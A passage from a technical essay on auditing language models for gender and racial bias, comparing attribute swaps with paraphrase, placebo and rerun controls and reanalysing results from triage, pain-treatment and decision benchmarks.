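With strong bias, the EEEC+ estimator overestimates both effects. Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect that a small share of the texts causes this. They ranked the texts by how closely the prediction for the altered representation matched the prediction for the true counterfactual. For gender, the correlation between estimated and true individual effects was above 0.75 among the best-matching 66% of texts.

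This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they selected the texts by the estimator's error. Dropping the texts where an estimator does worst will almost always make it look better on the rest. An auditor without true pairs couldn't select texts this way, because ranking them by error requires those pairs.

### Real reviews and a random explainer

Template sentences are easy to edit but unlike most real writing. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) tested estimators on reviews from the restaurant website OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews. Each rewrite changed one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and kept the rest the same. Five people then rated each of the 15,089 texts, including the originals, from one to five stars. In a toy example, praise for the lobster becomes criticism and the overall rating drops from four stars to two.

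The score for an estimator is its average error on individual reviews:

(1/N) × Σ distance(true change in output i, estimated change in output i)

This is stricter than comparing averages, because overestimates for some reviews can't cancel out underestimates for others. To estimate what would happen if a review criticised the food, the crude baseline finds another customer's review with the desired ratings on all four aspects and uses the classifier's output for that review. Abraham and colleagues compared this baseline with methods that included CONEXP, INLP and CausaLM, and found that most of them couldn't beat it. Good results on template sentences are therefore not enough to trust an estimator on ordinary prose.

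Lemberger and Saillenfest tested their own estimator on the same reviews and added a random explainer, which returns the difference between two random lists of probabilities. It is a placebo for the scoring method, since it knows nothing about the review or the classifier. Lower scores are better:

| What the distance compares | Random explainer | Another real review | Switched representation |
|---|---|---|---|
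| Direction of the change | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Size of the change | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Both methods beat the random explainer, but only slightly. Their scores on the combined measure had standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.10 across ten runs, so it is uncertain which method is better on that measure.

The random explainer is also easy to beat. Suppose the true change has length 0.6 and the random guess has length 0.7 and points at a right angle to it. The distance between them is √(0.36 + 0.49) = 0.92. An estimator that always answered "no change" would be off by only 0.6. Comparisons that score estimators by distance should also include this "no change" baseline, because a method that can't beat it gives the auditor no useful information about individual texts.

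Lemberger and Saillenfest also report signed average effects for these reviews. Changing the service from bad to good raised the classifier's rating by 1.36 stars in the true edits, compared with 2.02 according to their estimator. For food, the figures were 1.83 and 2.15. One possible reason for the higher estimates is that restaurants with good service tend to have good food too, so the estimator may credit some of the effect of food to service. That would be the same mistake as crediting the effect of an irrelevant sentence to gender.

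CEBaB can't test for that mistake where the true effect is zero, because all four of its aspects affect the rating. Even changing the noise level from bad to good raised the rating by 0.73 stars. It would be useful to add a fifth aspect that shouldn't matter, such as the day of the visit. The crowdworkers could change Tuesday to Wednesday, and every estimator should then give an estimate close to the small effect measured in the true pairs.

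### Random labels, planted objects and untrained networks

Researchers have tested other explanation methods on cases where there is nothing to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a model's representation. A probe may succeed because the representation encodes the property, or because the probe has learned the task itself. To separate these, they gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can only do this by memorising words, so they judged probes by how much better they did on the real task than on the random one.

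The same idea works for TReATE and INLP. An auditor can assign every text to group A or B by coin flip, run the estimator as if the group were a gender, and check the estimated effect. The true effect is zero because nothing in the text depends on the coin flip. This avoids a weakness of irrelevant sentences, which may have a real effect on the output. But because the text contains no information about the random groups, the estimator has less to remove and may disturb the representation less than it would for gender. The test could therefore underestimate the noise floor.

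In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes and trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. Attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, should give the dog more importance for the first classifier than for the second. Some methods were more prone than others to highlight features that didn't matter. The test assumes only that the dog matters less to the scene classifier, which may still use it to some extent. An auditor could likewise train one classifier to detect an irrelevant sentence and another to detect mood, and check whether an estimator reports a larger effect of the sentence for the first.

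*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many explanation methods can produce plausible results for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a careless statistical analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead fish. Even in a random network, replacing "she" with "he" in the input will usually change the output, so the true effect isn't zero. The auditor should therefore compute the untrained network's reference effect from true pairs and check whether the estimator's result matches it.

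### An experiment with the irrelevant sentence as the attribute

The main experiments on these corpora use gender, race, adjectives and topics as the attributes, and the irrelevant sentences are only background text. The results therefore don't show what effect an estimator would report for an irrelevant sentence, or how much of that sentence's influence it would attribute to gender.

An experiment to find out needs two irrelevant sentences. Sentence A is five times as likely in joyful texts as in others, so the mood classifier has a reason to react to it. Sentence B is equally common under every label. Both are equally common in texts about women and men, and gender is balanced across the labels. The experiment could run as follows:

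1. Train the mood classifier on these texts.
2. Make copies of the test texts with and without each sentence, and compute the reference effects of A, B and gender, both signed and unsigned.
3. Run each estimator three times, with the presence of A, the presence of B and gender as the attribute.
4. Fit the estimators for gender again on texts where A appears in 50%, 70% or 90% of the women's texts and in 50%, 30% or 10% of the men's, with the same shares under every label. Keep the mood classifier from the first step.
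5. Repeat everything with ten random seeds, and add a run that forgets a coin flip and one with extra training but no forgetting.

Sentence A is the positive control, so its reference effect should be large, and an estimator that gives an estimate near zero for it isn't sensitive enough. The reference effect of sentence B, the placebo, may not be exactly zero, because any extra words could change the classifier's output, so the estimate should match the reference. For TReATE, the two runs in the last step show how much of the estimate for B comes from retraining alone.

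The fourth step tests whether the estimator confuses the effect of the sentence with that of gender. The mood classifier stays the same, so the effect of gender on its output for any given text can't change. The added sentences may still change the average effect, so the auditor should compute the reference effect on the same mix of texts as the estimate. The estimator's error should then be the same at 50%, 70% and 90%. If the error grows with the imbalance, the estimator is attributing sentence A's influence to gender.

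A plain group comparison gives a useful scale for this error. If A raises the probability of joy by 0.10, the comparison will be off by 0.04 when the shares are 70% and 30%, and by 0.08 when they are 90% and 10%. An estimator meant to isolate the effect of gender should have a much smaller error.

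## Comparing a change of attribute with an irrelevant change

An auditor who can swap the attribute directly doesn't need the estimators that work without pairs, but still has to separate the effect of the attribute from the effect of the new wording. Yang and colleagues do this by making a second, irrelevant change to each text and testing whether the attribute swap moves the output more than the irrelevant change does. This comparison can miss a modest bias that mostly goes in one direction, and detecting one requires a signed test.

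### Three versions of each text

The method needs the model's output for three versions of every text:

1. The original, such as a 28-year-old woman's question about pain in her arms.
2. The attribute swap, which is the same question from a man.
3. The benign edit, which is the original with a change that shouldn't affect the answer.

The auditor measures how far the swap and the benign edit each move the output from the original's, then compares the two distances over all the texts. In the crossed design, the original, the swap and the benign edit would be W0, M0 and W1. The method has no M1, the man's text with the benign edit, so the auditor can't tell whether the edit changes the gender effect.

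Yang and colleagues tried two benign edits. One adds their fixed irrelevant sentence to the start of the text. The other is a length-matched paraphrase, which keeps the meaning and changes about as many tokens as the swap does. They rely mainly on the paraphrase because they can adjust its size.

To match the sizes, they count the tokens that the swap inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the number of tokens in the original. The resulting percentage is the target for the paraphrase. GPT-5.2 paraphrases the original, gets feedback on how much of the text changed, and tries again until it is within 0.5 percentage points of the target. If 50 attempts aren't enough, they keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target. In the question about arm pain, the swap changes a single token, and so does the paraphrase, which makes a "somewhat" intense ache "fairly" intense.

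### Why the size of the edit matters

The small Llama model changed more than twice as many answers when paraphrases altered 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, both for managing at home and for visiting a clinic. Comparing a one-word swap with a paraphrase that changes half the text would therefore make the swap seem harmless, while a long rewrite would seem to have a dramatic effect if the paraphrase changed only one word.

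A fixed sentence changes more text than a one-word gender swap and less than a long rewrite, so it matches neither in size. Yang and colleagues also tested rewrites in colourful language, which typically changed about half of the tokens. In the larger Llama model, the share of answers about managing at home that changed was 10 percentage points higher with these rewrites than with the fixed sentence, but only 2 points higher than with the paraphrases, so most of the 10-point difference probably came from the size of the edit.

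Matching works much better for small edits than for large ones. Of the 200 paraphrases that Yang and colleagues made to match gender edits, 196 were within the tolerance. Of the 196 meant to match edits of more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 were, and the others fell short by an average of 27 percentage points. An auditor can therefore expect a close match when studying gender swaps but not when studying writing style.

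Two edits with the same token count can still differ in other ways. A paraphrase into ordinary words won't show whether a model is reacting to odd phrasing, as Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect happens with "White president". *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes two further controls that could help. One puts an irrelevant personal detail, such as eye colour, where the race would go. The other uses an invented nationality, to test whether the model reacts to words simply because they are rare.

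### Measuring how far the output moves

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of texts for which the edit changes the model's answer:

flip rate = (number of texts with a changed answer) / N

Counting changed answers misses any change in probability that doesn't switch the answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes" and the text isn't counted.

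Yang and colleagues therefore prefer the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the probabilities directly. Let P be the list of answer probabilities for the original text, Q the list for the edited one, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k) / M(k)]

where k runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10), which gives a JSD of about 0.021. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 gives exactly the same number, so the JSD is unsigned.

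They also report mutual information and the phi coefficient, which measure how strongly the answers before and after the edit agree across the dataset. A lower value means the edit had more effect. Both become uninformative when a model gives almost every text the same answer. A negative phi means the edit tends to reverse answers, but it doesn't show in which direction.

*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) already used unsigned measures for name swaps. It put many names into the same sentence and averaged the standard deviation or the range of the resulting scores. Neither measure shows which names get higher scores. The range also tends to grow with the number of names, even if the score changes follow no pattern.

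The one measure in the set that keeps the direction of a bias is a regression coefficient. Let d be +1 if the swap turns a man's text into a woman's and −1 if it does the reverse, and let y be a score such as the log-odds of "yes". The model to fit is

y(swap) − y(benign edit) = β × d + error

where β estimates how much higher the score is for a woman than for a man. A second version of the regression predicts the score of each edited text from d and the original text's score. Yang and colleagues got nearly the same β from both.

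### Testing the difference

For the JSD, each text gives one number, the amount by which the swap moved the output further than the benign edit did:

D = JSD(original, swap) − JSD(original, benign edit)

A paired t-test then checks whether the average of D is further above zero than chance would explain:

t = mean(D) / [SD(D) / √N]

where SD is the standard deviation. The test is one-sided, because a swap that moves the output less than a paraphrase gives no reason to suspect special sensitivity.

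The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues estimate its uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw N texts at random from the N in the dataset, allowing repeats, and recalculate both flip rates, usually 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the swap's flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

The joint bootstrap draws each text together with its swap and its paraphrase. Texts close to the point where the answer switches tend to flip under either edit, so when a draw contains many of them, both flip rates rise and the difference between them hardly changes. Drawing the swaps and paraphrases separately would lose this stability.

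### The MedQA result

The flip rates of 14.9% and 14.1% given at the start come from MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. Yang and colleagues kept only diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't matter. They tested two smaller models, based on Qwen3 and Llama, that were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Flips, gender swap | Flips, paraphrase | p-value | JSD, swap | JSD, paraphrase | p-value |
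|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.285 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

The gender swap changed about 137 of the smaller model's 919 answers and the paraphrases changed about 130, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. The p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +3 points. If the two edits had changed answers independently, the standard error would have been about 1.6 points, so both edits probably changed the answers to many of the same questions.

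The larger model shows a small excess, with about 68 flips against 55. I consider this weak evidence, because neither p-value would pass if the usual threshold of 0.05 were divided by the four tests in the table. The results also don't show that the larger model is more sensitive to gender than the smaller one, since its excess of 1.4 points is well within the margin of error of the smaller model's 0.8.

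This comparison can't detect a consistent direction in how answers change, because the four possible answers are diagnoses with no natural order. Suppose the gender swap usually moved women's diagnoses from heart disease to anxiety, while the paraphrases moved answers around at random. The flip rates could still be 14.9% and 14.1%. To find such a pattern, the auditor would have to choose a signed outcome in advance, such as the probability of a psychiatric diagnosis for the woman minus that for the man.

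### Running the same text again

A simpler reference is available without a benign edit. The auditor can run the original text several times and measure how often the answer changes, since most language models choose their words partly at random. A gender swap should at least change the answer more often than rerunning the original text does.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a general version that also works for free text. The auditor collects several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the edited one, then measures how similar the original prompt's answers are to each other and to the edited prompt's answers. To test whether the difference between these similarities could be due to chance, the auditor pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them into two random groups, and recalculates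 the difference for each split. If few random splits give a difference as large as the real one, the edit probably changed the output.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this kind of noise in a clinical agent, a system in which a language model makes a series of decisions about a patient. They ran sixteen cases ten times each without changing anything. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the averages ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so an auditor can't assume that the noise level measured for one model or decision applies to another.

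Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most likely word each time, removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models run locally. Repeated answers from a model accessed through an outside provider still disagreed 2.3% of the time. If the deployed system uses a higher temperature, the auditor should measure both the noise and the bias at that setting.

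Another way to reduce sampling noise is to fix the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared patients on the same case and seed, which cancels some of the random variation within each pair but leaves the variation that comes from different wording. They also measured how often answers changed on a rerun.

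Rerunning the same text is a weaker reference than paraphrasing it, because a model at temperature zero may give the same answer every time and still change it whenever someone rewords a sentence. The noise floor measured from reruns would then be zero, so even replacing one word with a synonym could appear to have a significant effect.

Yang and colleagues found signs of this in their clinical cases. They tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model, drawing ten answers per prompt. In 14 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than sampling noise would explain, but in 12 of those 14 it didn't change them significantly more than a paraphrase did. Part of this gap may come from the tests, since the comparison with paraphrases used different measures and tested a stricter claim. The paraphrase is still the better reference for an auditor who wants to separate the effect of gender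 from the effect of wording.

### Why flip rates hide small effects

Even with a perfect reference, the flip rate responds very weakly to small effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive this for yes-or-no decisions. Let p₀ be the probability of "yes" for the man and p₁ the probability for the woman. If the auditor draws one answer for each, the chance that they differ is

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

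Two runs of the same text disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the part in square brackets is the sum of the two noise floors. The gender effect adds only its square to that sum.

Suppose the model recommends an opioid for 10% of men and 20% of otherwise identical women, with the same probabilities in every case. The noise floors are 18% for men and 32% for women, which average 25%, and the flip rate is 26%. A ten-percentage-point difference in treatment, which would matter a great deal to patients, raises the flip rate only one point above the average noise floor.

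Measuring the noise floor for both groups is also important. If the auditor had rerun only the women's texts, the noise floor would have been 32%, above the 26% flip rate, and someone could easily have concluded that the model treats women and men alike.

### Equal sizes, different directions

The main objection to comparing sizes is that a swap and a benign edit can move the output equally far on average even though only the swap has a consistent direction. Suppose a gender swap changes the log-odds of "yes" by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across texts. A paraphrase changes them by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.12. If both follow normal distributions, the results are:

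| | Gender swap | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, with sign | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average size of the change | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average squared change | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A test that compares average sizes will almost certainly find nothing. The JSD is unlikely to do much better, since for small changes it is roughly proportional to the squared change in log-odds. Yet with 70 texts, the signed average for the swap gives

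t = 0.5 / (1 / √70) ≈ 4.2

which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests if there were no gender effect.

The same thing can happen with flips. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each change 40 of 400 decisions about pain medication, a flip rate of 10%. The paraphrase adds the drug in 20 cases and removes it in 20. The swap from man to woman removes it in 28 cases and adds it in 12, so the model recommends the drug to 16 fewer patients when they are described as women. McNemar's test, which uses only the changed decisions and assumes that without an effect each is equally likely to go either way, gives a p-value of about 0.017 for the swap.

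Bellibatlu and colleagues checked this with simulated audits of 300 cases. When the swap raised the probability of a decision by up to 0.10 in every case, about 12.2% of decisions flipped and McNemar's test detected the effect in 94% of the audits. When the swap raised the probability in half of the cases and lowered it in the other half, 11.7% of decisions flipped, but the test reached significance in only 5% of the audits. An auditor who cares about both kinds of shift therefore needs both kinds of measure, because the flip rate can't distinguish a shift in one direction from shifts in both, and McNemar's test, which depends on direction, almost always misses shifts that cancel out.

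An audit of emergency triage shows how far the size and direction of an effect can diverge in real models. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, swapped the gender in more than 9,000 patient descriptions and asked five models how urgent each case was. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, the most of any model, but rated women as less urgent only 0.92 times as often as men. Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in 11.7% of pairs, with a ratio of 1.34. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed fewer ratings than Nemotron, but its ratio was 2.15. Ranking these models by flip rate would therefore put Nemotron above DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had the strongest tilt against women of the three.

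The ratio can mislead too, because it leaves out how often the ratings change. If it covers every changed rating, women fared worse in a net 1.7% or so of Gemini's pairs, and men in a net 1.8% or so of Nemotron's. The two models' net differences would then be nearly the same size, in opposite directions. The net share is easier to interpret than either the flip rate or the ratio alone.

Yang and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend regression when the auditor expects a bias in a particular direction. They used it to find the shift away from "professor" for women in their biographies. But they generally advise using the JSD and similar measures as the main evidence. The simulation behind that advice covers only effects that average zero across texts, where a signed test is least useful. In a re-analysis of 70 decision scenarios, they used only the unsigned tests.

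For a bias audit, I would make the signed test the main one, because people who worry about gender bias usually expect one gender to do worse, which is a claim about direction. Comparing sizes is also useful because it can reveal a model that gives weight to gender but favours women in some texts and men in others.

A signed result can be clear even when the effect is small. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed the gender, role or education of simulated survey respondents and divided the average signed change in their answers by its standard deviation across respondents. This ratio is high for a model that shifts everyone by the same tiny amount, so the study also compares the shift with the spread of answers among real people. In a bias audit, reporting the shift in log-odds or percentage points also shows how large the effect is.

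### When the paraphrase isn't neutral

Yang and colleagues warn that imperfect paraphrases make their tests conservative. A paraphrase that shifts the meaning raises the reference, as does a control sentence that carries real information, so a gender effect has to be larger to be detected. They therefore read a non-significant result as "indistinguishable from the reference", which doesn't rule out a gender effect.

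Paraphrases that change too few tokens make the swap look more important than it is. This mainly affects comparisons with long rewrites, where most paraphrases changed fewer tokens than intended.

A noisy paraphrase can also weaken the signed test. In the example with 70 texts, t was 4.2 when the auditor compared each swap with the original. If the auditor compares it with the paraphrase instead, as in the first version of the regression, the paraphrase's random changes add to the error. If the two sets of changes are independent, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5 and t falls to about 2.8, so the signed test is worth running against the original text as well.

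### When the swap has a direction of its own

The comparison with the original has a weakness too, because editing itself may push every score the same way. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a language model to reproduce triage scores from a hospital in Bordeaux, where a lower score means a more urgent case. In one test, they changed only the gender cues in the written notes. Scores fell more often than they rose both when men were turned into women (by a margin of 10.3% of records) and when women were turned into men (12.3%).

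Most of the effect evidently came from the editing. An auditor who edited only the men's records would have concluded that the model treats women as more urgent, and one who edited only the women's records would have concluded the reverse.

With swaps in both directions, the auditor can separate the two. Let e be the effect of editing and g the effect of being a woman instead of a man. Then

e + g = −10.3

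e − g = −12.3

so e is −11.3 and g is +1.0, assuming that editing affects men's and women's records equally. The model therefore rates women as slightly less urgent. This fits the result for the full swap, which changed both the notes and the recorded sex. There the woman's version was more likely to get the less urgent score by 1.1 percentage points, although 8.4% of all scores changed.

A regression on d does the same calculation, but only if it includes a constant term or has equally many swaps in each direction. The Bordeaux data contained 40,082 men's records and 32,362 women's. Without a constant, the regression would give

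(40,082 × −10.3 − 32,362 × −12.3) / 72,444 ≈ −0.2

which has the wrong sign. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their biographies by using equal numbers of men and women.

If an auditor can't swap the attribute in both directions, for instance because the audit inserts a word into a text that doesn't mention race, they can subtract the signed effect of inserting an irrelevant word. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, inserting "Black" raised five models' average F1 score on one task by 0.102 and "White" raised it by 0.025, while the irrelevant word "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Subtracting the effect of "standing" gives about 0.110 for "Black" and 0.033 for "White". Because the subtraction keeps the signs, a consistent effect of the attribute can still be detected even when the irrelevant word changes individual outputs just as much.

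## What bias audits found once they added a control

Most published bias audits changed an attribute and measured how far the output moved, without making an irrelevant change for comparison. In 2026, several teams repeated such audits with this control or built it into new ones. Some of the reported effects were no larger than the effect of rewording a sentence. Others held up, and a few are unresolved because nobody has tested whether the output shifts mostly in one direction.

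### Medical triage

MedPerturb is a set of 100 patient descriptions, some written by GPT-4 and others taken from a Reddit forum where clinicians answer health questions. For each patient, a model decides whether they can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic or emergency department, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. Gourabathina and colleagues, who created the benchmark, changed the patients' gender or writing style and reported that these changes affected language models more than they affected human experts.

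Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They made four kinds of change: swapping the patient's gender, removing every sign of it, adding expressions of doubt such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. They compared each change with a paraphrase meant to be the same size, using five measures that don't show which gender comes off worse. Across three questions and two models, they ran 120 tests.

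Only five tests were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language in the smaller model. In that model, the share of answers about managing at home that changed was 17 percentage points higher with the colourful version than with the paraphrase. No gender test was significant. Swapping the gender changed as many answers as the paraphrase did in four of the six combinations of model and question, and one more in the other two.

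The style changes looked stronger when Yang and colleagues compared them with their fixed sentence about a family member. In the smaller model, colourful language changed answers about managing at home 26 percentage points more often than the fixed sentence did, and expressions of doubt changed them 12 points more often. Much of this probably reflects the amount of text changed. Swapping the patient's gender didn't change more answers than the fixed sentence either, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding a sentence usually changes more text than swapping gender.

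With 100 patients, these tests could also have missed a moderate effect. If the swap and the paraphrase each changed about 6% of answers independently, the difference would have a standard error of 3.4 points. The swap would then need to change about nine more answers than the paraphrase to pass the corrected threshold. On the question about resources, the smaller model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 original descriptions, which left little room for a difference.

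The larger model did react to gender. Its answers to two of the three questions changed more after the gender swap than when Yang and colleagues reran the same text. The results don't show that it reacted more to gender than to a synonym. They also don't show whether it treated women and men differently on average. A signed test could show this, but Yang and colleagues don't report one for MedPerturb.

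*EQUITRIAGE*, the emergency triage audit by Young and Matthews, reports the direction of rating changes. Before running it, they decided to treat changes in up to 5% of ratings as random variation. All five models exceeded that threshold when the patient's gender and first name changed. When they reran Gemini-3-Flash to check the random variation, its rating changed for only 2 of 499 patients. But they checked only this model, and through a different provider from the main audit.

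The audit contains another possible noise floor for all five models. In one condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions of each description and made the pronouns neutral. The two versions should then be identical, so any difference in rating should be random. They present this condition as a way to reduce bias, but it can also serve as a control. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the woman's version got the less urgent rating more often than the man's.

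| Model | Ratings changed, gender and name swapped | Ratings changed, identity removed | Ratio, swapped | Ratio, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |

For three of the five models, swapping the gender changed only slightly more ratings than this noise floor, or fewer. The comparison is rough because removing the identity might itself make a model less stable, as seems likely for Nemotron. Still, 5% was probably too low a threshold for these three models. DeepSeek's changes clearly went in one direction more often than the other, although its flip rate alone would suggest no gender effect.

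A control that changed only names supports the finding for DeepSeek. Young and Matthews replaced each patient's first name with another of the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". DeepSeek changed 9.9% of its ratings, almost as many as when the gender changed too, but the changes were split almost evenly between more and less urgent (a ratio of 1.02), for a net difference of about 0.1 percentage points. When the gender also changed, DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man's in about 3.8%, a net difference of 4.4 points. This imbalance was largest for chest pain, where the woman's version was rated less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's in 10.

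The finding for Gemini is less certain. Changing the name but not the gender gave a ratio of 0.82, when it should have been about 1. The net difference, roughly 1.8 points, is as large as in the full swap but in the opposite direction. Young and Matthews ran this control through a different provider from the main test, which may have caused some of the changes. Repeating both tests with one provider would show whether Gemini's ratio of 1.34 holds up.

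### Pain treatment

Logé and colleagues created Q-Pain, a set of 50 short cases that each end by asking whether to give the patient pain medication. They reported in 2021 that GPT-2 Large, an early language model, was more likely to refuse treatment to Asian men than to other groups.

Yang and colleagues reran the test on the same model. Four races and two genders make eight groups and 28 pairs. After correction, five pairs differed significantly in the probability of refusal, compared with seven in the original study. The largest difference was 2.9 percentage points, between Asian and Hispanic men. They then ran the same kind of test on their two controls. The paraphrases had a significant effect in 18 of 28 tests, and adding "This patient record has been reviewed" had a significant effect in all eight groups.

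They conclude that the racial differences may largely reflect GPT-2's sensitivity to any change of wording. That is possible, but these tests compare each change's effect only with zero, so they don't show whether changing the race had a larger effect than the control sentence. The control sentence also can't explain the gap between Asian and Hispanic men, because neither text contained that sentence.

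Another result from the same paper suggests that a gap remains. Yang and colleagues compared Black and Asian men with White men whose cases began with the control sentence. The log-odds of treatment were 0.034 higher for the Black men and 0.087 lower for the Asian men. If both comparisons used the same White men's texts, the effect of the sentence cancels in the difference between them:

−0.087 − 0.034 = −0.121

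GPT-2 would then still be less likely to treat Asian men than Black men. At a treatment probability of 50%, the gap would be about 3 percentage points, close to the 2.5 points found in the original kind of comparison. The cause could be the patients' names rather than their race, and neither control tests for this.

Yang and colleagues found no significant racial difference in two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, but the tests were imprecise. For Qwen3-8B, the p-values imply standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 log-odds, so only a disadvantage of more than about 0.5 would have been significant.

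Young and Matthews's audit of pain management provides much stronger evidence on newer models. They gave the Q-Pain cases and six cases of their own to 17 models, some at several settings. They either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name, and compared each patient with a White man. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

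The results also limit how large any difference might be. On the Q-Pain cases, the models' ratings of pain severity differed by no more than about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The opioid results are less precise and allow for differences of up to about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid.

When Young and Matthews corrected only for the comparisons within each model setting and outcome, six differences were significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. In human care, by contrast, Black patients tend to receive less pain treatment.

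When race and sex were stated, Gemma 3 changed its decision about a strong opioid in 17.9% of reruns of the same prompt, but in only 5.7% of pairs where the patient's identity changed. The two patients in each pair shared a seed, while the reruns used different ones, so the lower rate doesn't show that changing the patient's identity made the model more consistent. When the patients also had different seeds, the rate was 19.3%. Reruns provide a fair noise floor only if their random variation matches that of the comparison.

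Across the Study 2 results, changing the identity changed the answer slightly more often than a rerun did. With different seeds in both cases, the median excess was 0.5 percentage points and the largest was 4.2.

Some of the apparent differences came from a single name. In the six cases written for the audit, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men when names were the only cue. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than those for Greg Baker, but only 0.010 higher than those for Todd Walsh, the other White man. If an audit had used only Greg Baker, the effect of his name could have been mistaken for a bias against White men.

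An audit can find no bias merely because the models copy their answers from the text they are given. In a pilot test, the descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Race couldn't affect a copied number, so Young and Matthews removed the ratings before the main tests.

### Loans, jobs and other decisions

DiscrimEval asks models to make yes-or-no decisions about people. Tamkin and colleagues created it and used it in 2023 to audit Anthropic's Claude 2.0, and they found that the model favoured women and racial minorities in some settings. Yang and colleagues tested the two Llama models on 70 of its scenarios, comparing a White 60-year-old man with 14 profiles that differed from him in gender, race or age.

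The average differences in the larger model were substantial, but none of the 14 contrasts differed significantly from a paraphrase. These are some of the results for that model, with the smallest p-value from the five measures:

| Change to the profile | Average change in log-odds of "yes" | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1.00 | 0.032 |
| Native American | +0.89 | 0.089 |
| Hispanic | +0.77 | 0.161 |
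| Non-binary | +0.70 | 0.161 |
| Female | +0.33 | 0.048 |
| 20 years old | +0.06 | 0.007 |
| 100 years old | −0.72 | 0.044 |

The corrected threshold was about 0.0036. The p-value for changing the age to 20 came closest to it, although the average effect was only 0.06. Changing the race to Black raised the log-odds by an average of 1.00 but had a larger p-value. This can happen because the tests ignore the direction of each effect, while the averages keep it. The younger profile presumably raised the score in some scenarios and lowered it in others, which would mostly cancel out in the average.

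A signed test might well have given a different result. With 70 scenarios, an average increase of 1.00 would pass the corrected threshold if its standard deviation across scenarios were below about 2.8, but Yang and colleagues don't report it. They say their regression is less suited to these data because it compares each profile with a single reference. But they have the log-odds for the reference, the changed profile and the paraphrase in every scenario, so they could test whether the profile and the paraphrase shift the score by different amounts on average.

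Even a significant signed result wouldn't establish whether the model favours minorities. All the racial contrasts replace "white", a word that Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect sounds odd when stated explicitly. If that word lowered the score, every other race would appear to have an advantage. The Llama results also don't show whether the original finding about Claude 2.0 was correct.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for racial bias in hiring, lending and medical triage, using names to signal race. It followed a study by Lukk on charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side.

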